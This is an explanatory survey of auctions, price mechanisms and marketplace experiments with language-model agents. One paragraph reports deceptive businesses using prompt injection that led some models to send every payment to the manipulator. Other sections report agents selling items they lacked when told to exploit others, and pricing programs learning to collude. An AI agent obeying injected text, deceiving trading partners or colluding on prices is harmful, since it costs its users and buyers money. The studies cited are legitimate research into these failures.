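In the first robot example, the robot at 10 runs all three errands at a cost of 6. Without it, the other robot would travel 9 instead of 0, so the payment is 9 and the profit is 3. In general, an agent's profit is what the others' cost would be without it, minus the total cost of the chosen division. The agent cannot influence the first amount, so it does best when the total cost is as low as possible, and an honest report helps the auctioneer find such a division.

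*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that rules for matching participants, designed for perfectly rational people, worked more as intended among language-model agents than among humans. It also warns that markets of such agents may need stricter protection against false reports.

The auctioneer must find the cheapest division of tasks exactly, then solve the problem again leaving out each winner in turn to work out the payments. For robot routes, this is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which can take impractically long to solve exactly, and an approximate solution can make lying profitable again.

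Bidders can also collude. If three agents have costs of 5, 6 and 10 and bid honestly, the winner is paid 6. If the second agent stays out, the winner is paid 10, and the two can share the extra 4. The arrangement is stable because the second agent cannot profitably undercut a rival whose cost is 5.

Finally, an honest bid is only as accurate as the agent's cost estimate. Suppose a job would cost any of three agents 10, but they estimate 6, 8 and 16. The most optimistic agent wins, is paid the second-lowest bid of 8, and loses 2. Economists call this the winner's curse.

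### Prices that follow demand

Some resources, such as processor time, come in many identical units, so a posted price can replace separate auctions. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed "agoric" systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs buy computing resources from each other. A high price gives a program reason to use less of a resource, even if it doesn't know who else needs it. Michael Wellman's market-oriented programming (1993) used markets to solve allocation problems. Agents state what they would buy or sell at different prices, and software looks for prices that balance supply and demand. Wellman applied it to moving goods through a shared transport network.

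A simple rule for finding such a price is

new price = old price + k × (demand − supply)

Suppose 100 hours of processor time are for sale, and at price p the agents want 200 − 10p hours. Demand equals supply at a price of 10. If the price starts at 4, the agents want 160 hours, 60 more than are for sale. With k = 0.05, the price rises to 7, then 8.5, then 9.25, and approaches 10. With k = 0.2, it jumps to 16, where demand is 60 hours below supply, then falls back to 4 and keeps alternating between the two, much as agents with outdated load reports swing between servers. With a larger k, the swings grow.

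With one good, smaller price steps solve the problem, but in 1960 Herbert Scarf showed that they may not when there are several goods. His example has three agents, each with one unit of a different good. The first owns good 1 and wants equal amounts of goods 1 and 2, the second owns good 2 and wants equal amounts of goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants equal amounts of goods 3 and 1. Supply equals demand for every good when all three prices are the same. Now suppose good 1 costs twice as much as each of the others. Its owner is richer and buys more of good 2, so the price of good 2 rises while that of good 3 falls. The price of good 1 does not fall at first, because demand for it still equals supply. The prices keep circling the point where all three goods are in balance, however small the steps.

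Prices settle if all the goods are substitutes, meaning that buyers switch to the others when one becomes more expensive. Time on two similar servers meets this condition, but processor time and memory may not, since programs need them together.

Real markets have further sources of instability. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. US regulators found that a program had been selling 75,000 stock-index futures at a rate tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs then bought and resold contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical electricity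 grid in which trading agents herd and prices become volatile.

### How well language models predict their costs

An agent needs a rough estimate of the resources a job will take before it can bid sensibly. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to predict whether they would solve each of 93 software problems in one attempt and how many tokens they would use.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens |
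|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The success rates are similar, but only the two Claude models forecast success on individual problems better than a constant guess at the average rate would have.

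Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the predictions into bids, with a $2 penalty for failure. If p is the predicted chance of success, an agent breaks even at

bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) ÷ p

Leaving out the small token cost, Gemini's average prediction gives a bid of about $0.15, and GPT-5.2's gives $1.16. Both models succeeded 80.6% of the time, which would justify a bid of about $0.48. Each model bid alone against a buyer's limit that varied randomly between $0 and $1. Gemini won 84.6% of these auctions and GPT-5.2 only 5.4%. GPT-5.2 earned less than one cent per problem, compared with $0.385 if it had correctly predicted which problems it could solve.

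In a separate test, a market in which the six models competed for work solved 29 of 50 problems, while GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24 and used about 25% fewer tokens. A second run of the market solved 23, and the same six models solved 27 when a central manager assigned the problems. The two market runs differed by six problems, so the test cannot show whether bidding or central assignment is better. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports an experiment in which having a leading model manage the others cost four times as much as letting them compete and produced worse results.

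Some error in cost forecasts is unavoidable because the cost varies from run to run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs of the same agent on the same problem could differ by up to 30 times in token use, though the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Eight models also predicted how many tokens they would use on 500 problems, after a chance to inspect them. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation, and all eight models tended to guess too low. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens to make the prediction as to work on the problem.

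Newer models still predict their own token use poorly. In Ouyang, Yue and colleagues' *TokenCast* (2026), agents gave ranges that were meant to contain the actual token use 90% of the time but did so only 52.7% of the time. A forecaster trained on records of earlier runs reached 82.0%. Its single-number forecasts before a task began were on average slightly worse than the best alternative, and its main advantage came after the agent started work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that one trial run of a new task predicted its cost under other settings with a correlation of 0.72, but the trial itself costs money. A contract that lets the parties revise the price after the first few steps might therefore work better than a fixed bid.

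### Correcting the bids

A buyer can also adjust bids using information about the bidders. Fradkin and Krishnan first gave each model a summary of its own record on other problems. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from about 11 to 6 percentage points, but average profit in the simulated auctions stayed around eight cents per problem. The models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but still did not predict well enough which problems they would solve.

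*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) corrects each agent's stated confidence using results on earlier tasks of a similar type, then gives the task to the agent with the highest corrected confidence minus a charge for cost. With this correction, the auction did better than a single model on all five benchmarks, though by only 0.2 percentage points on scientific programming. The largest gain, from 48.2% to 56.9%, came on questions about scientific papers, where one model was better at finding the relevant figure and another at reasoning about it. Without the correction, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks. The charge for cost was so small in these tests that it only broke ties, so the results provide little evidence about bidding on price.

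In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model each submitted a short plan as a bid. Software, rather than the models, estimated the cost from the plan's length and the model's price, and all four models rated the plans. A cheaper model that was losing could study past winning plans and submit a new one.

| | Web research: correct | Price per million tokens | Coding: correct | Price per million tokens |
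|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Auction | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |

Four existing systems that choose a model in other ways were all less accurate overall than the auction, and none beat the largest model alone. But the savings are measured in price per token, so they overstate the savings per task if the smaller models used more tokens.

In *IEMAS* (2026), the platform predicts each agent's cost, speed and quality before matching agents with clients. These designs move knowledge from the bidders to the auctioneer, which makes them less dependent on self-assessment but brings back the central planner that markets were supposed to replace. The agents in Agora and in the auction of plans earn nothing from winning, so neither system tests whether agents would misstate their costs for profit.

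### Buying and selling unfinished work

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe a system in which an agent buys a task in its current state, does one step and sells the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward. Each agent's language model stays fixed, while a small separate network learns how much to bid from the agent's profits and losses.

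Suppose the last step costs an agent $0.10 and earns a reward of $1, so the unfinished task is worth $0.90 to it. If its only rival would pay at most $0.80, the agent can win by bidding just above that. It pays its bid to the agent that did the previous step, so part of the reward goes back to agents that did earlier steps.

In a second-price auction, the buyer would do best by bidding honestly and would pay $0.80. But the seller has to receive the full $0.90 for the reward to pass back correctly, so someone must supply the missing $0.10. Gemp and colleagues considered these subsidies impractical and had buyers pay their own bids in the main tests.

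If there is only one possible buyer, it can bid almost nothing. The seller then cannot cover its costs and drops out, which may leave the agent that supplied it with only one buyer too. In a simulated market for translations with one agent per language pair, the whole chain collapsed this way. With two competitors per pair, two of the four methods of learning to bid kept the market going, and with four, all of them did.

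On questions that required searching several separate collections of documents, the market succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a single controller using the same small model and 78.8% for one using a larger model. The market cost 0.10 cents per question, about three times as much as the small controller but a tenth as much as the large one. When the agents learned to bid by another method, the market succeeded only 40.0% of the time. On questions that combine two facts, the market did about as well as the small controller (85.0% against 84.8%) but cost about eight times as much. Most of that money went on a central model that rated each agent's relevance, so this market was not fully decentralised either.

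In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) added bankruptcy. Agents pay each other for the right to act, those that run out of money disappear, and the software creates variations of the rich ones. A new agent bids slightly more than its competitors, which guarantees it one chance to act, and its bid never changes afterwards. On mathematics problems, a group of agents limited to specialised roles and short answers improved from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%, below the 51.9% that a single unrestricted agent scored. The group's best run reached 57.0%.

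Agents can also bid for the right to send messages. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), they share a message budget and learn to bid according to how much each message would help the group relative to its length.

### Bidders that can be copied

Unlike human contractors, software agents can make exact copies of themselves. In the earlier second-price example, an agent with a cost of 5 received 8 and made a profit of 3. If an independent copy with the same cost also bids, the payment falls to 5 and the profit disappears. The buyer gains, but Gemp and colleagues point out that no owner has a reason to create such a competitor.

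But an owner may gain by passing off one agent as two. Suppose a buyer needs two tasks done, and a rival offers to do both for 10 but will not do just one. An agent that can do each task for 3 would receive 10 for the pair under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. If it registers as two agents, each bidding 3 for one task, the mechanism pays each 10 − 3 = 7, or 14 in total. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues analysed such false-name bids in 2004. Copying an agent makes these bids easy, because each copy can do the work.

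Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that such problems come from applying rules made for people. A human contractor is one person who has a skill, does the work, is liable for it and collects the payment. With software, these roles can belong to different parties. Gurney and Morstatter describe three ways to treat a copy:

- As a new supplier, it owns its skill, takes on its own tasks and keeps its earnings.
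- As licensed capacity, it does a single task and disappears, and the original's owner collects the payment.
- As a successor, it inherits the original's commitments but not its money. The original and its copies share responsibility for a task, and whichever completes it receives the payment.

If a copy counts as licensed capacity, the owner can take on more work without creating a competitor. A buyer would often prefer an independent supplier, because the competition would push prices down.

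Gurney and Morstatter simulated all three sets of rules with 16 route-planning agents, 16 copies and 64 tasks. The agents found the same routes in the same time under each set, and only ownership, responsibility and payment differed. The simulation shows that software can carry out the rules, but it does not test whether they are efficient or how agents would exploit them. Every task succeeded, so no successor had to remedy another agent's failure.

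## Marketplaces where agents negotiate for people

Auctions have fixed rules for bidding and choosing a winner, but most shopping is less structured. A customer looks around, asks questions, perhaps haggles, and stops when an offer seems good enough. In two experiments, language-model agents handled this whole process. Microsoft simulated hundreds of customers and businesses, so it could calculate the best possible result and measure how far the agents fell short. Anthropic worked with 69 people, who had real belongings to sell and received what their agents bought.

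### Ordering from simulated restaurants

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a market in which every customer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. A central server connects them and offers five actions:

- Search, which returns the names and descriptions of businesses.
- Send a text message.
- Propose an order, with items, quantities and prices.
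- Pay, which accepts a proposal.
- Fetch new messages.

Only assistants search and pay, and only service agents propose orders. An assistant usually has to ask a business about prices and extras such as parking.

All the data were synthetic. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras. For each customer, the software created several businesses that sold those items at randomly varied prices, but only some offered the extras. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another.

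Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. Flautas cost $11 on average, so the value is $22. A restaurant that has live music and charges $10 gives a utility of $12. One that charges $9 but has no music gives −$9, which is worse than buying nothing.

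Customer welfare is the total utility of all customers. It is highest when each customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements. In the larger restaurant market, this maximum is about $2,200, or $22 per customer.

With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models all did better than two simple rules, which were to pick any business with the right menu or to pick the cheapest such business. They did less well against a third rule, which picks at random among businesses that also have the right extras. When the search instead returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and several other models came close to the optimum. The agents could therefore question businesses and choose among good candidates, and most of the welfare they lost was lost in finding those candidates. Alibaba's Qwen3-14b did badly even with perfect search results, sometimes quitting without paying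 and sometimes buying far too much.

### More results, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues also varied the number of search results from 3 to 100, while the market itself stayed the same size. The accompanying blog post, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, gives approximate figures for the restaurant market:

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
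|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | 110 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |

The post's text gives GPT-5's lower figure as 1,400, but the chart shows about 1,100, which matches the 44% fall that Bansal and colleagues report. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more.

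Every model did worse with more choice, but for different reasons. Gemini contacted almost every business it found and still lost about a fifth of its welfare. Sonnet 4 contacted few businesses and often picked ones that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up an agent's context and bring in poor offers early, which the agent then accepts. The same agents did well with three results, so shortening the list would probably recover much of the loss, provided the search ranks businesses sensibly.

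### The advantage of answering first

Agents strongly favoured whichever business sent a proposal first. These are the shares of purchases that went to the first, second and third proposals in the restaurant market:

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

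Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain because the samples seem small. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. Sonnet chose the first proposal 14 times and the third once, a ratio of 14. If one more of those purchases had gone to the third proposal instead of the first, the ratio would have been 6.5. For GPT-4.1, in the contractor market, the ratio was only 4.5.

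It is also unclear how much taking the first offer hurt customers. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a related test of list position, and they describe no other set for the test of proposals. If the offers were the same, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. The result would still matter to businesses, because a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

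The order of the search results had much less effect on the stronger models. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, found the same when options appeared side by side. Each of 28 models chose among hotels in 3,600 tasks, with the order of the options reversed in a second round. Five small models took the first hotel at least 88% of the time, but the other 23 responded to what the hotels offered. Most models can evidently compare offers they see together, so part of the problem may be that they do not wait for more offers. The manager in a Contract Net collects bids before choosing, and a marketplace could likewise hold proposals until a deadline and then deliver them together, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

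The experiments also included deceptive businesses. Some claimed fake awards or invented reviews, some made alarming claims about competitors, and some used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the customer's agent in ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models sent every payment to the manipulator under prompt injection, and the open models were also misled by the fake awards and reviews.

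### Do newer models bargain better?

There seems to be no published rerun of the marketplace with 2026 models. The nearest thing is a follow-up from the same company, Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests one buyer against one seller. The seller opens with a price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer has to negotiate. The score is the buyer's share of the available gain:

score = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

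If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $80 scores 0.5 and a price of $98 scores 0.05.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly every deal, but their average scores were close to zero, meaning they paid almost as much as their users were willing to pay. Instructions to check every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12. Microsoft also compared each step with what a competent negotiator would do, and found GPT-4.1 careless in 95% of the tasks. The three newer models usually followed the right steps but still got poor prices.

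The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini 3 Flash was also the buyer, it did as badly as the other models, so a stronger seller cannot fully explain the low scores. The set-up probably favours the seller, who always names the first price. If a buyer starts from that price and settles once the price drops below its limit, it will end up near the limit. The test shows that newer models can still be poor advocates, but a fair comparison of buyers and sellers would also need runs in which the buyer names the first price.

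### Real belongings and unequal agents

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting the employees. One participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and the agent did so throughout.

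Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know which run was real or how the runs differed. After they answered a survey about all four, Anthropic revealed that run A was the real one, and participants met to exchange the goods. The 186 deals in run A were worth just over $4,000.

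Random assignment makes the comparison of models convincing. Someone with a good bicycle to sell will do well with any agent, so Anthropic compared the same people, or the same items, under different models. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
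| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The first three results are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the last two are not. The price effects are modest in dollars but large for this market, where the average price was $20.05 and the median $12. If the two effects are additive, an item sold by Opus to Haiku would fetch $5.13 more than the same item sold by Haiku to Opus, a difference of about a quarter of the average price. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

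Anthropic notes that the price estimates have a weakness because it assigned the models at random, but not the deals. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its advantage came from choosing whom to deal with, and the estimates overstate its skill at haggling, though the owner gets the same money either way.

Instructions mattered much less than the model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell.

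The participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company, traded with colleagues and had received $100 to spend. The users of both models came from this same pool, so the comparison between the models is sound for these people. However, the general satisfaction, and the 46% who said they would pay for such a service, may not carry over to the public. The experiment also does not show what would happen among strangers, with professional sellers or cheats, or with models from competing companies.

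### Noticing a bad deal

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. An average near 4 could hide opposite complaints that cancel out, but participants also showed no significant preference between the agents' results. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results (p = 0.345). With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant.

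Their indifference may be partly reasonable. Each person took part in about five deals per run, so losing about $2.50 on each adds up to about $13. The two runs also left them with different items, and someone might prefer a slightly overpriced lamp to a well-priced book. Outside an experiment, customers can't see what a better agent would have paid for the same item, so they would have even less information for judging their own agent.

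Microsoft's simulation and Anthropic's market, Project Deal, reveal different kinds of loss. In the simulation, the software records every price and every customer's needs, so it can measure efficiency exactly, but only under an invented formula for what customers value. In Project Deal, the values were real, but nobody knows the best possible outcome. The agents left most of the 500 or more listed items unsold, and nobody can tell how many a better market would have sold. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. Anthropic was struck by how well the agent had guessed its owner's taste, but the purchase was wasted, and no analysis of prices would show that.

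The experiments also test fairness between different parties. Every customer in a Microsoft run had the same model, so the unfairness was between fast and slow businesses. In Project Deal it was between owners of strong and weak agents. Kireyev's hotel tasks suggest that models also differ in how they weigh price against quality, which users would hardly notice. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. Neither result is necessarily wrong, since the expensive rooms were often better, but the user never chose between saving money and staying somewhere nicer.

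A missing or misdescribed item should be easier to spot than a poor price. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated second-hand market where 100 agents traded for 30 days. The model under test then took over 20 of the agents for another week, in some runs with instructions to exploit other traders. The table shows the share of those agents' agreed sales that went through even though the seller did not have the item available or had overstated its condition.

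| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, much of the trouble came from agents promising the same item to several buyers, which all five models did. The platform allowed this because it did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Wang and colleagues designed it this way to copy real classified sites, where sellers keep track of their own promises. A marketplace built for agents could lock an item once its seller accepts an offer.

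Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of attempts to promise an item twice from 71 to 107. They also raised the number of deals from 1,457 to 1,921. The pressure therefore mostly increased trade, and attempts per deal rose only slightly.

In these simulations, the instructions to exploit others raised average earnings per agent from $20 to $33 a week, mostly through sales of items that the sellers had never held. Buyers had inspected the item first in nearly all the bad deals, but the simulated inspection returned only the quality recorded with the listing. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the earnings as if inspections revealed every problem and buyers then refused to pay. With this change, the instructions raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18. Real inspections would catch fewer problems, and the few bad deals that remained under those instructions after the recalculation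 had all been shipped without an inspection. Inspection also could not have helped Haiku's users, who overpaid for goods that were as described.

### A designed economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues proposed rules for such markets shortly before these experiments. They expect a large economy of trading agents to emerge whether or not anyone plans it, and to be "permeable", meaning that money and shocks pass freely between it and the human economy. They would prefer that people design it deliberately and control what passes through. One method is a separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. If trading agents then set off something like the flash crash of 2010, less of the damage would spread to the human economy.

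Tomašev and colleagues point out that complete separation would make the agents' economy useless, because people want real goods and services from it. Separation works better for trials. Three of the four Project Deal runs were in effect sealed markets, in which Haiku's users lost only imaginary money and Anthropic still learned that a weak agent is a disadvantage. Neither experiment tested whether a crisis would spread. Separation also would not fix the failures that did occur, since an agent that overpays in a special currency leaves its user with less of it.

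To make the market fair, Tomašev and colleagues draw on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user starts with the same amount of agent currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Suppose two users have 100 credits each. The first values an hour on a fast computer at 80 credits and access to a dataset at 40. The second values the hour at 50 and the dataset at 60. The hour sells for 55 credits and the dataset for 45.

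| | First user's view | Second user's view |
|---|---|---|
| The hour and 45 credits left | 80 + 45 = 125 | 50 + 45 = 95 |
| The dataset and 55 credits left | 40 + 55 = 95 | 60 + 55 = 115 |

If the first user takes the hour and the second takes the dataset, neither envies the other. But suppose the first user's agent negotiates better and gets the hour for 30 credits. The second user would value the first user's hour and remaining 70 credits at 120, but values their own dataset and 55 credits at 115, so the division fails the test.

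Project Deal comes close to testing this idea, because everyone started with the same $100. Opus still sold for more and bought for less. Tomašev and colleagues anticipated this problem, acknowledging that more capable agents may bid more effectively. But the experiment doesn't refute the idea, because its agents haggled freely, and skill at haggling matters less in an auction that rewards honest bids. Agents in such an auction would still have to know what things are worth to their users, and Project Deal's ten-minute interview did not reveal that one user owned a snowboard. A simpler remedy is to give everyone an equally good agent, as in runs A and D, but that would be hard to enforce in a market open to outside agents.

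The envy test also relies on people's own judgement of their results. Eleven of the 28 people who had both models preferred Haiku's results, even though Haiku generally got worse prices. A market could therefore pass the test while some users steadily lost money, if they did not notice or did not mind.

Equal budgets also need reliable identities. If every registered agent gets a budget, someone can register a hundred agents and collect a hundred budgets, much as a bidder can profit by using false names. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "proof of personhood", a credential showing that an account belongs to one unique human. It could rely on people vouching for each other or on an iris scan. Neither experiment tested the problem of false identities, because Microsoft created all the participants in its experiment and Anthropic's participants were all its employees.

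One proposal for handling reputation is a digital certificate that an agent can carry from one platform to another. A marketplace signs a statement about a seller, the seller stores it, and a buyer's agent checks the signature. An agent that checks for signatures could then catch a restaurant that lists a made-up award in its description. But a certified business can still hide instructions in its text, and certificates don't make a customer's agent wait for a second offer.

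The value of a certificate also depends on what it records. Tomašev and colleagues give "successful transaction completion" as one example. In BazaarBench, the platform recorded 86% of the tested agents' deals as complete under ordinary instructions and 83% when the agents were instructed to exploit others, so a certificate based on that record would barely have distinguished the two groups. Assuming that inspections revealed every problem, the figures were 70% and 56%, so a certificate would be more informative if it recorded what buyers found when they received the goods. The market also let traders rate and report each other, yet faulty deals kept going through in the last ten days of its first month. There was no comparison market without ratings, so we cannot tell whether the ratings reduced the number of faulty deals.

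Penalties for a bad reputation can also harm honest sellers, because the platform often cannot check whether a claim is true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) compares penalty rules by adding the share of buyers who relied on an invented claim to the damage done to honest sellers. It also tracks how much of their sales honest sellers keep. A rule that drove out every dishonest seller would still rate poorly if it also drove out many honest ones.

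## Pricing agents that learn to collude

Buyers can also lose out when every seller is honest and every item is as described, if the sellers keep their prices high together. Human sellers usually have to talk to arrange this. Since about 2020, economists have studied whether pricing programs can do it without communicating or being told to by their owners.

### Why repetition can keep prices high

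Suppose two sellers each buy a product for $10. Every day 100 customers buy one unit each from the cheaper seller, as long as the price is no more than $20. A monopolist would charge $20, the monopoly price, and earn $1,000 a day. If both sellers charge $20, they split the customers and earn $500 each, but a seller that drops to $19.99 gets all the customers and earns $999. The other seller then has a reason to charge $19.98, and so on down to about $10, the competitive price, where neither earns anything. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

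If the sellers meet every day, undercutting has a later cost. Suppose they all charge the monopoly price until someone undercuts, and from then on they all charge $10 forever. Let M be the daily monopoly profit, n the number of sellers, and δ the discount factor, which is what a dollar earned tomorrow is worth today. A seller that holds the price earns a total of

M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + … = M ÷ (n(1 − δ))

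A seller that undercuts earns about M on the first day and nothing afterwards. Holding is at least as profitable if M ÷ (n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (n − 1) ÷ n

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and eight need at least 0.875. Eight sellers have to be more patient because each earns only $125 a day by keeping the collusive price, while undercutting still brings in nearly $1,000.

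Impatience rarely stops a cartel. At 5% interest a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 0.9999 dollars today, which satisfies the condition for more than 7,000 sellers. Detecting who undercut and settling on a price are harder. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* cites the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. Our sellers could therefore sustain a price of $14 as well as $20, and charging $10 every day is also an equilibrium. The argument also requires an uncertain ending. If everyone knows which day is the last, all the sellers undercut that day because nobody can punish them afterward. That removes the threat of punishment on the day before, and so on back to the first day.

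The theory thus shows that high prices are possible, but not that a program would find them.

### Learning prices by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning programs did. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits, one for each combination of a situation and a price. The situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged in the last period. After each period the program updates one entry:

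new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. It starts with no knowledge of demand or its rival, but it can learn to respond to a price cut because the situation includes the rival's last price.

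The products in this market differ slightly, so a seller keeps some customers even if its rival is cheaper, and the competitive price is above cost. With a cost of $1, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the sellers got from one towards the other by their profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

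A profit gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the sellers earned as much as a monopolist would. Pairs of Q-learning sellers typically ended up between 70% and 90%.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one trained seller to cut its price and then let both programs continue. The rival cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price over the following periods. This temporary price war is milder than a permanent one, but it deters price cuts in the same way if the first seller loses more from it than it gained from the cut. Calvano and colleagues found similar behaviour with unequal costs, more sellers and uncertain demand.

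### High prices without a strategy

In 2023 Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated programs that used batteries to buy and store electricity. The programs could not observe each other's decisions, so none could have identified a rival to punish, but they still reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin suggested that the programs had simply stopped exploring too early.

The earlier game with two sellers shows how this can happen. Suppose a program with no memory of past prices undercuts in a round when its rival also undercuts, and records a profit of 1. Later both hold the high price, and it records 3. If it stops exploring then, it will keep its price high permanently, even without a threat of retaliation, because it never learned that undercutting a rival that holds would earn 5.

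Later work supports the objection. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can sustain high prices without punishment, and that less exploration makes this easier. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which sellers that explored enough did not collude. Other details of the set-up also matter. In experiments summarised in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), profits fell when sellers could choose from more finely spaced prices, and fast learners exploited slow ones instead of colluding with them.

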